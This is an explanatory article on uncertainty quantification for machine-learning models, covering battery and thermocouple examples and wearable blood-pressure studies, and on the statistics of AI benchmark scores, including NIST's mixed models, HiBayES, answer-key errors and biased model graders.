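Three requirements concern what the uncertainty must include. It must cover random effects (aleatoric uncertainty) and the effects of insufficient data. For example, a network trained on cells between 10 and 40 °C should give a much wider interval for a cell at −20 °C. The method must also propagate the uncertainty of the inputs, which many machine-learning methods treat as exact. *Analytical results for uncertainty propagation through trained machine learning regression models* (2024) provides formulas for this for several kinds of model and checks them against a Monte Carlo calculation. However, the formulas treat the trained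 model as fixed, and Adel and colleagues want a method that combines input uncertainty with uncertainty about the model's parameters.

At the top of the pyramid, the method must be principled, meaning its uncertainty has a precise definition, and scalable, meaning it works for large models. These requirements conflict because most ways of reducing the computation make the uncertainty less precisely defined.

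### What four methods guarantee

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, instead of a single value for each. Its developers choose a distribution before training, called the prior, and use Bayes' theorem to update it to favour weights that fit the data. The network's prediction is an average over the updated distribution. If the prior and the noise model are right and the calculation is exact, its prediction intervals have the right probabilities given the data. Large networks don't meet these conditions, because nobody has real prior knowledge about millions of weights and the exact calculation would take far too long.

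Developers therefore use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times, each time switching off randomly chosen units of one trained network. They treat the spread of the results as the epistemic uncertainty. Harris and colleagues warn that the resulting networks may be too similar because they all come from the same trained network. The spread also depends on the proportion of units switched off, so a developer can change the stated uncertainty by changing that setting, without learning anything about the battery.

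An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, like the five in the battery example. If network m predicts a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m², the variance of the combined prediction, whose mean is μ*, is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ(μ_m − μ*)² + (1/M) Σσ_m²

The first term is the disagreement between the M networks, which is epistemic, and the second is their average noise, which is aleatoric. For the battery cell they are 0.16 and 0.04, and the thermometer's 0.09 has to be added separately. Ensembles come with no general guarantee. Networks trained on the same cells can make the same mistake, so their disagreement can be small when it should be large. Harris and colleagues treat the combined distribution as a bell curve, which is an approximation. If three networks gave 57 °C and two gave 61 °C, the curve would peak at 58.6 °C, which none of them predicted.

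A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a function called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. This gives the model's uncertainty "an explicit measure of distance" from known examples, in the words of NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a software guide. With a common kernel and a single noise-free training example at distance d, the variance is

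u² = s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where s is the uncertainty before any training and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. If s is 3 °C and ℓ is 10 °C, the uncertainty is zero at the training example, 1.4 °C at a distance of 5 °C, and almost the full 3 °C at a distance of 30 °C. These figures are exact if the kernel is right. If a chemical reaction sets in abruptly at 70 °C and the kernel assumes smooth changes, the process will give a narrow interval just above 70 °C, where it should give a wide one. The exact calculation also becomes about a thousand times longer when the training data grow tenfold.

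Conformal prediction works with any trained model. Suppose the developers hold back 99 cells, measure the core temperature of each and sort the network's errors by size. The 90th smallest error is 1.1 °C, so for each new cell they report the network's estimate plus or minus 1.1 °C. If the new cell is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that the order in which the 100 cells came carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for n held-back cases and a target of 1 − α,

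1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. The guarantee does not depend on how good the network is, because a poor network gets wide intervals. But it fails if the new cells come from a different factory, and it applies only to the average over all cells. If four-fifths of the cells are new and the intervals always contain their temperatures, they can miss half of the old cells' temperatures and still reach 90 per cent overall. Developers can make the intervals wider for difficult cells by dividing each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty before sorting, although how well this works depends on how accurate those estimates are.

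The methods meet NPL's requirements to different degrees:

| Requirement | Bayesian neural network | Ensemble | Gaussian process | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model bias | Needs a flexible network | Networks can share a bias | Needs a suitable kernel | Bias widens the intervals |
| Generalisability | Averaging over weights helps | Averaging over networks helps | Often good with little data | Overfitting widens the intervals |
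| Random effects | Yes, if it models noise | Yes, if each network models noise | Yes | Included but not separated |
| Insufficient data | In principle | Partly | Yes, through distance | Only if the model's own uncertainty reflects it |
| Propagation | Needs an extra step | Needs an extra step | Needs an extra step; formulas exist | Covers only input errors like those in the held-back data |
| Principled | Yes, if exact | No | Yes | Yes, for exchangeable cases |
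| Scalable | Only if approximate | Yes, at several times the cost | Only if approximate | Yes |

### Checking stated probabilities

When a model chooses a label instead of estimating a number, its uncertainty is usually expressed as a probability. The model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time when its stated probability is 80 per cent.

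To measure this, testers sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct labels. Suppose they have 1,000 predictions:

| Predictions in bin | Average stated probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065. A reliability diagram, which plots the share correct against the stated probability, also shows the direction of each gap. This model is overconfident in the two upper bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest.

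The calibration error depends on the choice of bins, since overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. A low error doesn't make a model useful. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, a model that gives every woman a probability of 0.6 per cent is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone decide whom to recall. Testers therefore also look at sharpness, or how far the model narrows down the possibilities.

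Developers can often improve calibration after training. A neural network calculates a raw score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. In temperature scaling, developers divide all the scores by one number, T, chosen using data held back from training. If two labels have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 per cent, which falls to 73 per cent when T = 2. The order of the labels doesn't change, so the model's accuracy stays the same. A single value of T cannot correct a model that is overconfident about some kinds of case and underconfident about others.

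Levene's *Calibration in machine learning* notes that the standard used to calibrate an instrument is generally more accurate than the instrument. In probability calibration, the standard is the set of labels treated as correct, which may contain errors. Harris and colleagues note that some collections of heart recordings have inaccurate labels because software assigned them instead of experts. A model tested against such labels could appear overconfident because some of its correct answers were counted as mistakes.

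### A thermocouple that checks itself

NPL has applied these ideas to its own self-validating thermocouple. A thermocouple measures temperature through the voltage between two different metals, but in a hot furnace the metals degrade and the readings drift. NPL's version has a small ingot near its tip, made of a metal with a known melting temperature. While the ingot melts, it absorbs heat without getting hotter, so the reading plateaus. If the metal melts at 1,329 °C and the plateau is at 1,326 °C, the thermocouple reads 3 °C low at that temperature, and the user can correct for this without taking it out of the furnace.

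*Integrated self-validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 °C* (Tucker, 2018) describes a version with a ceramic sheath 7 mm across, the same as on an ordinary industrial thermocouple. One industrial trial lasted 400 days, according to EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes. However, someone still had to find the start of each plateau by eye on a graph, which is slow, and impractical where no one is watching. *Towards digitalization of temperature measurements* (Pearce, Veltcheva and colleagues, 2022) points out that automatic control systems rely on their sensors, so the readings have to be validated.

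In *A Machine Learning Approach to Automation and Uncertainty Evaluation for Self-Validating Thermocouples*, Bilson, Thompson and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise the shape of the plateau and estimate, with an uncertainty, when melting begins. Each of the model's few parameters describes a feature of the plateau. On test data from CCPI Europe, which makes the thermocouple under licence from NPL, the model detected every plateau. Its predictions of drift had a cross-validated R² of 0.99, meaning they accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the drift of thermocouples the model had not been fitted to. The typical error was therefore about a tenth of the drift's standard deviation.

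These results are strong, but they measure only the accuracy of the predictions. To test the stated uncertainties, the team would have to count how often the intervals contained the true drift. The task also suits machine learning unusually well, because the model only has to find a point in time and physics provides the reference temperature. If the model places the start of melting a few seconds late, the reading has hardly changed, so in the GUM's terms the sensitivity coefficient is small.

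### Blood pressure and heart rhythm from a wearable sensor

Medical predictions have no physical reference standard to check them against. The European project QUMPHY, whose members include PTB, NPL and LNE, studies the uncertainty of models that interpret photoplethysmography. Smartwatches use this technique to shine light into the skin and record how the reflected light varies with each heartbeat.

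*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on two tasks, using a large and a smaller neural network for each task. The first task was to estimate surgical patients' blood pressure from ten-second recordings. A sensor inside an artery measured their true pressure. In one version of the task, the training and test recordings came from the same 1,293 patients. In the other, the 144 test patients were not in the training data.

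For systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure figures, the networks' lowest average error was 8.4 mmHg for known patients and 12.3 mmHg for new ones. Predicting the median pressure from the training data for every new patient would have produced an average error of 14.9 mmHg, only 2.6 mmHg more than the networks' best result.

Conformal prediction also did worse on new patients. Bench and colleagues applied it to the large network with intervals meant to contain the true systolic pressure 68 per cent of the time. The intervals met this target for known patients but contained the true pressure only about 59 per cent of the time for new ones. The network's own intervals had reached about 65 per cent, so conformal prediction made coverage worse despite its formal guarantee. For new patients, its wider intervals did meet their target of 95 per cent, while a plain ensemble, which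 has no formal guarantee, met both targets.

Bench and colleagues suggest that the held-back patients and the test patients were not similar enough, though they do not rule out a fault in how they implemented the methods. The first explanation is plausible because the 16,200 held-back recordings came from only 45 people, and recordings from one person resemble each other. A recording from a new patient is not exchangeable with the held-back ones, and the effective sample size for this purpose is closer to 45 than to 16,200.

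The second task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, in 25-second recordings from a wrist sensor. Bench and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout with the smaller network and then adjusted its probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to held-back data. The adjustment reduced the expected calibration error across all recordings from 0.071 to 0.048. But it increased the error within each true diagnosis, from 0.02 to 0.23 for recordings without atrial fibrillation and from 0.22 to 0.34 for those with it. Bench and colleagues conclude that the methods favour overall reliability and are biased towards the more common class.

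Part of this gap would appear even with perfect calibration. Suppose a model labels 300 recordings as normal and 100 as atrial fibrillation, each with a probability of 80 per cent, and exactly 80 per cent of each group are correct. The model is then right about only 57 per cent of the 140 recordings with true atrial fibrillation (80 detected and 60 labelled as normal), but 92 per cent of the 260 normal ones. A doctor still needs to know that the model's confidence is misplaced for so many of the people who are ill. The error for each diagnosis shows this, but it can be large even when the model's probabilities are well calibrated in the usual sense. The test recordings also came from just 24 people, five of them without the condition.

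Harris and colleagues recommend that developers first choose a method that expresses uncertainty in the form the user needs, such as an interval or a probability, and then compare several settings of the method on small groups of similar cases as well as on the whole test set. Ideally developers would check the uncertainty of each individual prediction, but Harris and colleagues find that robust metrics for this are lacking. This is partly because a patient either has atrial fibrillation or does not, so a single case cannot show whether 80 per cent was the right probability. Testers have to pool similar patients, and the result depends on which patients they treat as similar.

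### How far this carries over to free text

The GUM applies to quantities, so it does not cover a paragraph written by a language model. It does not cover single labels either. The International Vocabulary of Metrology defines labels as nominal properties, but neither document covers how to evaluate their uncertainty. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension to do this. Free text is harder to handle because it lacks the fixed list of labels that lets a classification model give each possible output a probability.

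A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities across an answer gives the probability of its exact wording. If a model is equally likely to answer a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", each wording has a probability of about a third, even though all three name the same city. The uncertainty that matters to a user is about the answer's meaning, so measuring it requires grouping the wordings that mean the same thing.

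One way to estimate the uncertainty of an output is to ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. If nine answers mean Canberra and one means Sydney, the model's estimated probability for Canberra is 90 per cent. This is similar to measuring the disagreement in an ensemble and has the same weakness, because a model that has learned a false fact may give the same wrong answer every time. If developers turn off the random element in the model's choice of words, the ten answers will usually be identical, but they will be no more likely to be true. In metrological terms, this improves repeatability without reducing the uncertainty about the right answer. Rewording the question would instead test how sensitive the answer is to its input.

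NPL's requirement about insufficient data is especially hard to apply to text. Engineers can calculate how far −20 °C is from a training range of 10 to 40 °C, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a legal question is from training data that covers much of the web.

Probability calibration carries over well to short answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Testers can group the answers by stated probability and calculate the expected calibration error as before. (The uncertainty of the model's average score over all the questions is a separate quantity.) Longer answers are harder because they contain many claims. If a report makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36 per cent. In practice, claims are rarely independent because one early mistake can lead to several others, so a single probability for the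 whole report would be of little use. A probability for each claim would help more, but people would first have to agree on how to divide the report into claims.

Conformal prediction can also work with text, for example by producing a set of answers that has a 90 per cent chance of including a correct one. The main obstacle is the condition of exchangeability. People ask about new events, and an AI agent chooses each step based on the last, so the questions a model receives in use will differ from those its developers held back for calibration. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises this problem for laboratories in which AI selects the experiments. It recommends mixing reference materials with the real samples and deciding before the run how large a shift in the reference results should halt the work. After a halt, staff would recalibrate and set aside every observation since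 the last valid check. A chatbot's operator could similarly mix questions with known answers into its daily traffic, though this would detect a decline only on the kinds of question the operator included.

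## The error in a benchmark score

Suppose a language model answers 70 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly. That score has an uncertainty separate from the model's confidence in any one answer. The size of the uncertainty depends on whether the score describes only those questions or all questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all such questions and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of each.

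### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. Each is an estimand, the exact quantity that a statistical calculation tries to estimate. The equivalent in metrology is the measurand. The average score is usually the best estimate of both accuracies, so a report that gives only the average doesn't show which one its writers meant.

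Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one trial and wrongly on the next. This randomness is the only source of statistical error in benchmark accuracy. Testers who repeated every question thousands of times would know the benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but they would still be unsure of the generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

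The relevant accuracy depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends accuracy on the fixed set of problems for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and accuracy on the wider population when the problems stand in for a class of tasks. Most buyers want to know the accuracy on the wider population. According to *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024), the aim of a language-model benchmark is to find out how well a model should perform on similar tasks, but evaluators usually report only the average on the items they have.

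### One hundred questions, ten trials each

Two variances determine the uncertainty. Let p_j be the probability that the model answers question j correctly. The between-question variance, σ_b², is the variance of p_j from one question to another. The within-question variance, w, is the average of p_j(1 − p_j), and it is zero for a model that gives the same answer every time. For n questions with K trials each, the variances of the average score are

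benchmark accuracy: u² = w/(nK)

generalized accuracy: u² = (σ_b² + w/K)/n

Suppose testers put 100 questions to a model ten times each. Its mean accuracy is 0.70, the between-question variance is 0.12 and the within-question variance is 0.09. The 95 per cent margins are 1.96 times u:

| Quantity | u | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | √(0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.0095 | ±1.9 points |
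| Generalized accuracy | √((0.12 + 0.009)/100) ≈ 0.036 | ±7.0 points |
| All 1,000 answers treated as independent | √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000) ≈ 0.0145 | ±2.8 points |

The margin in the last row is wrong for both accuracies. Its formula divides the sum of the two variances, 0.21 (0.70 × 0.30), by 1,000, as if the testers had written 1,000 different questions. The margin is too narrow for generalized accuracy because there were only 100 questions. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because differences between questions create no uncertainty when the questions are fixed.

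Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same two errors in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. For the typical model, treating all runs as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. When they calculated the uncertainty for new problems correctly, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95 per cent level.

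Testers can estimate both variances from the results. They calculate the share of correct answers to each question, p̂, and average p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) across the questions to get w. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the small number of trials. In the example, the variance of the 100 shares is about 0.129, and dividing it by 100 gives u² for generalized accuracy directly. Testers need at least two trials per question to separate the two variances.

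Extra trials do little to narrow the margin of error for generalized accuracy. In the example, the margin would be ±9.0 points with one trial per question. Ten trials reduce it to ±7.0, and no number of trials could bring it below ±6.8. In the programming test, Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14 per cent, largely because models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems.

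New questions help more but also cost more, since someone has to write and check them. If a question costs c_p and an answer costs c_g, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

K* = √((w/σ_b²) × (c_p/c_g))

trials per question. In the example, with a question that costs as much as 100 answers, K* is about 9. If a question cost as much as ten answers, it would be about 3.

The difference between two models' scores on the same questions can often be measured more precisely than either score. Suppose a second model scores 65 per cent, also with a margin of ±7.0 points for generalized accuracy. If the two errors were independent, the difference of 5 points would have a margin of ±10 points. However, a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends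 analysing the difference on each question. If the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.8, the margin for the difference falls to about ±4.5 points, and the first model's lead is statistically significant.

### The mixed model

The formulas above use one model's results at a time. Keller and colleagues add a second approach, the generalized linear mixed model, which analyses the results of many language models together. Biostatisticians and educational testers have used such models for a long time. In a simple version, the probability p_ij that language model i answers question j correctly is given by

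log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = β_i − d_j, with d_j ~ N(0, σ_d²)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a probability of 50 per cent and about 2.2 at 90 per cent. The capability of language model i, β_i, is a fixed effect, so the analyst estimates it separately for each model. The difficulty of question j, d_j, is a random effect, meaning that the analyst treats it as a draw from a bell curve with variance σ_d² to account for the sampling of questions.

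Suppose a language model has a capability of 1. Its chance of success is 73 per cent on a question of average difficulty (d = 0), 27 per cent at d = 2 and 95 per cent at d = −2. Generalized accuracy is the average of this chance over the bell curve of difficulties. If σ_d is 2, it is about 65 per cent, less than the 73 per cent for an average question, because hard questions lower the chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

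Question difficulties can reveal faults in a benchmark. If strong language models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question doesn't fit the equation, and it may be ambiguous or marked against a wrong answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each question, partly so that others can check whether it works as intended.

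Two tasks with the same average score can have different variance components. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. In "Penguins in a Table", language models answer word problems about small tables of data. In "Formal Fallacies", they decide whether an argument is valid. The tested models averaged roughly 83 per cent on both, but on the penguin task their answers to each question were more consistent from trial to trial, and their performance varied more between questions. If a model scores 83 per cent on both tasks, the two variances must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, for each task, so the task with more of one has less of the other. Testers who want a more precise result should therefore add questions to the penguin task, while extra trials are more useful for Formal Fallacies.

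### NIST's study of 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages.

In a simulation, the analyst sets the true accuracy and can check whether the estimates recover it. With a well-specified mixed model, the estimates of generalized accuracy were correct, and the intervals were narrower than those from methods without a regression model. But a simulation that follows the mixed model's assumptions cannot show how well the model performs when real data violate them.

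On GPQA-Diamond, NIST compared three methods:

| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the standard deviation of the results divided by √n | Intervals far too wide | Valid, but the widest intervals |
| Average over repeated trials, with a separate formula for each accuracy | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, but needs more assumptions |

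The methods produced similar accuracies but differed in the width of their intervals. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report a higher score on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that its model is better at graduate-level science.

The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels, such as "undergraduate" or "expert", were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, benchmark designers cannot rely on such labels to make a test harder for AI.

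According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, NIST considers the mixed model most appropriate when the benchmark is not very large, when there are many language models to test, or when the evaluator wants to know how difficult each question is or where the variation comes from.

CAISI, NIST's centre for testing the most capable models, uses a closely related equation from item response theory, a method developed for scoring exams. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used 16 benchmarks to estimate the capability of each of 35 models and the difficulty of each task. Each extra 200 points of capability triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4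 mini scored 749 ± 46. If the errors are independent, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 ± 54 points, which is not statistically significant.

### Where the assumptions fail

The simple mixed model gives each question one difficulty for all language models, so the more capable of two models should have the better chance on every question. CAISI's own results contradict this. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 on the common scale, which implies three times DeepSeek's odds of success on any task. DeepSeek did better on all three mathematics benchmarks, with 97, 96 and 96 per cent against 92, 95 and 94. Its low overall score comes from other fields, such as software engineering and abstract reasoning. An analyst can add terms that let a model be better at some subjects than others, but must know which terms to add. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared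 Evaluation* (2026) uses a mixed model to compare six language models, and presents its own first attempt as an example of what goes wrong when the random effects are misspecified.

The simple mixed model also assumes that questions are independent of each other once the analyst has allowed for capability. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or the same question in several languages. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions but only 250 distinct problems, each in ten languages. Miller calculated a standard uncertainty of 0.86 points for one model on MGSM when treating the questions as independent, and 1.62 points after grouping the translations of each problem. On DROP, a reading test, grouping the many questions about each passage tripled the uncertainty. A mixed model needs an extra random effect for each passage or problem to account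 for this dependence.

Exam boards usually have thousands of candidates and a modest number of questions, while benchmarks have few models and many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks to test whether item response theory still works in this setting. The classical methods of fitting its equations could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Leading models often have similar capabilities, so their distribution can easily depart from a bell curve.

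All the formulas for generalized accuracy, with or without a mixed model, treat the questions as a random sample of a population. Benchmark designers rarely choose questions at random. Nobody has a list of all graduate-level science questions to sample from, for example. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on a programming website and acknowledge that treating these as a sample of a wider population is an idealisation. The ±7.0 points in the worked example is therefore the uncertainty in accuracy on an imagined population of questions that resembles the 100 used.

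Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, for example by plotting the estimated question difficulties to see whether they form a bell curve. NIST considers this an advantage of the mixed model because a failed check can reveal a problem in the benchmark's design. However, these checks cannot show that the questions represent a population if they were not sampled from it.

### HiBayES and small samples

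Some tests are too expensive to repeat often. Running an AI agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, so testers may have fewer than 20 results for each kind of task. The formulas in the worked example need more data than that, because they assume that averages follow a bell curve and that the variances are well estimated. For example, if an agent succeeds on all five of its tasks, the estimated variance and the margin are both zero, even though five successes are weak evidence that the agent would always succeed.

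*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for such cases, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. It is also a mixed model, with levels for individual tasks, subjects and language models. The main difference from NIST's approach is that the analyst states a prior for every unknown quantity, including how much subjects differ from each other.

The estimates for small groups then move towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent solves 9 of 10 cybersecurity tasks, its average over all subjects is 60 per cent, and the standard deviation between subjects is 10 points. At 60 per cent, the sampling variance of 10 results is 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.024, while the variance between subjects is 0.01. The weight on the agent's own cybersecurity score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.024), or about 0.29, so the estimate is 60 + 0.29 × 30, or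 about 69 per cent. If it had solved 90 of 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.81 and the estimate 84 per cent. (HiBayES makes this adjustment on the log-odds scale, but the principle is the same.)

With so few results, the prior matters a great deal. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 47 per cent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning questions. Their prior for the standard deviation between the two subjects put 95 per cent of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the subjects were about 1.8 apart. The thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With only 20 answers per subject, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates close together and hidden most of a real difference. Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors and advise analysts to check what results a prior implies before using it. They also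 note that a stated prior is open to criticism, unlike an assumption hidden in a standard formula.

In the same example, the average over all the answers is about 78 per cent, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, at about 66 per cent, and Luettgau and colleagues say the plain average overestimates it. But 78 per cent is correct if the estimand is performance on that set of questions, and 66 per cent is correct if it is performance with coding and reasoning counted equally. Statistics cannot determine which of these a user needs.

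In another test, Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents. On most tasks, the models succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial model that did not give each task its own probability of success fitted these results poorly, so they replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's probability from a distribution that can have peaks near 0 and 1. UK AISI's summary of the work, *HiBayES*, reports that the replacement fitted better and showed that more reasoning effort improved the performance of some of the language models.

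One of the method's rules for comparing models is doubtful. Luettgau and colleagues treat two language models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. However, a model tested on only five tasks has a very wide interval, which could contain the intervals of much better and much worse models. It would then count as equivalent to all of them, although the testers had learned almost nothing about it. It would be safer to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then check that the whole interval for the difference between the models lies within that limit.

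An interval should be wide when there is little data, whichever method the analyst uses. In a joint evaluation with the UK institute, NIST reported a wider interval for the cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 than for other models because Kimi K3's estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

Even a correct interval accounts only for the error from sampling questions and from randomness in the answers. An error that affects every trial in the same way stays in the average, however many trials the testers run.

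One such error comes from questions that do not represent the intended use. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about physics and half about chemistry, and a model scores 80 per cent on physics and 50 per cent on chemistry. Its average is 65 per cent, but its expected accuracy is 56 per cent for a laboratory where four-fifths of the questions are about chemistry. The laboratory can correct for this by changing the weights of the two subjects. Changing the weights does not help when the questions differ in form, which is a failure of construct validity. For example, if the benchmark is multiple-choice and the laboratory's chemists ask open questions, the benchmark contains no data on how well the model answers them.

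The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that includes the UK and the United States, advises testers to make prompts, interaction and task difficulty resemble real use as far as practical. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that automating can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

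Wrong answer keys also cause errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 of 100 four-option questions, and a model's true accuracy is 70 per cent. The model loses marks for correct answers to those five questions and occasionally gains one by choosing the same wrong option as the key. Its expected score is about 67 per cent, 3 points too low, which is more than the ±1.9-point margin for benchmark accuracy. The problem is worst near the top of the scale. GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in CAISI's test, and a model that answered everything correctly would get the same score if 4 per cent of the keys were wrong. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites audits in which defective questions changed scores without any change in the ability being tested. Under the GUM's rules, testers should correct the faulty keys they find and add an uncertainty component for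 those they may have missed.

Testers often use a language model to grade answers that have no single correct wording. The grader has a sensitivity, the share of good answers it accepts, and a specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects. Suppose these are 90 and 80 per cent. A model whose true accuracy is 70 per cent then scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 69 per cent, only one point too low. But a model whose true accuracy is 40 per cent scores 48 per cent, so the measured gap between the two models is 21 points instead of 30.

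A grader can also favour one model over another. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly, and the grader rejects 10 per cent of each model's correct answers. If it accepts 20 per cent of one model's wrong answers but 35 per cent of the other's, perhaps because the second writes more confidently, the models score 69 and 73.5 per cent. Adding more questions would narrow the confidence interval around this false lead until the lead appeared statistically significant.

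Graders differ widely in quality. *StatABench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis, compared three language models with four human raters using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.51, GPT-5 0.25 and Grok-4 0.19. The team chose Gemini as its grader, although its agreement with the raters was only moderate. Costa notes that changing the grader can change the scores of the same answers, so a score should always come with the grader's name and version. A fixed program used as a grader can also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a website's automatic tests to grade programs, and they warn that these tests can accept a faulty program, an error their formulas do not account for.

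The International Network recommends validating automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and checking the grader for bias. The human scores can also be used to correct the automated ones. Suppose a grader gives 1,000 answers an average score of 69 per cent, and on a random 100 of them its average is 3 points higher than that of human markers. The corrected score is 66 per cent, and its interval must include the uncertainty in the 3-point correction, which is based on only 100 answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free program that applies such corrections, but cites evidence that they perform poorly with very few human-marked examples. If the grader and the human markers both favour confident writing, the correction will not remove that bias.

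Testers who use several graders must also decide whether their estimate covers only those graders or all capable ones. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models used four prompts to rate the appropriateness of language learners' responses. The reliability of the combined ratings was 0.93 when the three graders were treated as a sample of all capable language models, and 0.98 when they were treated as the only graders of interest. The higher figure is correct only for claims about what those three graders would decide.

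## Reliability and robustness when conditions change

Testers who want a precise accuracy score average out the variation between runs, but that variation matters to people who rely on the system. They also need to know how it behaves when someone rewords a request, a database fails or a new hospital adopts the system. These are four separate quantities to measure, although the institutes often group them. Levene and colleagues, for instance, put reliability, resilience and robustness under one abbreviation, R3.

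### Four properties and a test for each

Consider an AI agent that books follow-up appointments for a breast-screening service. It reads a doctor's letter, looks up free slots in a database and makes the booking. Testers can measure each property by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

| Property | What the testers change | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nothing; they repeat the same tasks | Probability of completing a task on all of five runs |
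| Robustness | The inputs, for example by rewording letters | Success rate on the changed inputs |
| Resilience | They cut the database connection for two minutes | Share of bookings that end up correct, and time until performance is back to normal |
| Generalisability | The source of the data, such as a new hospital or a later year | Success rate on the new data |

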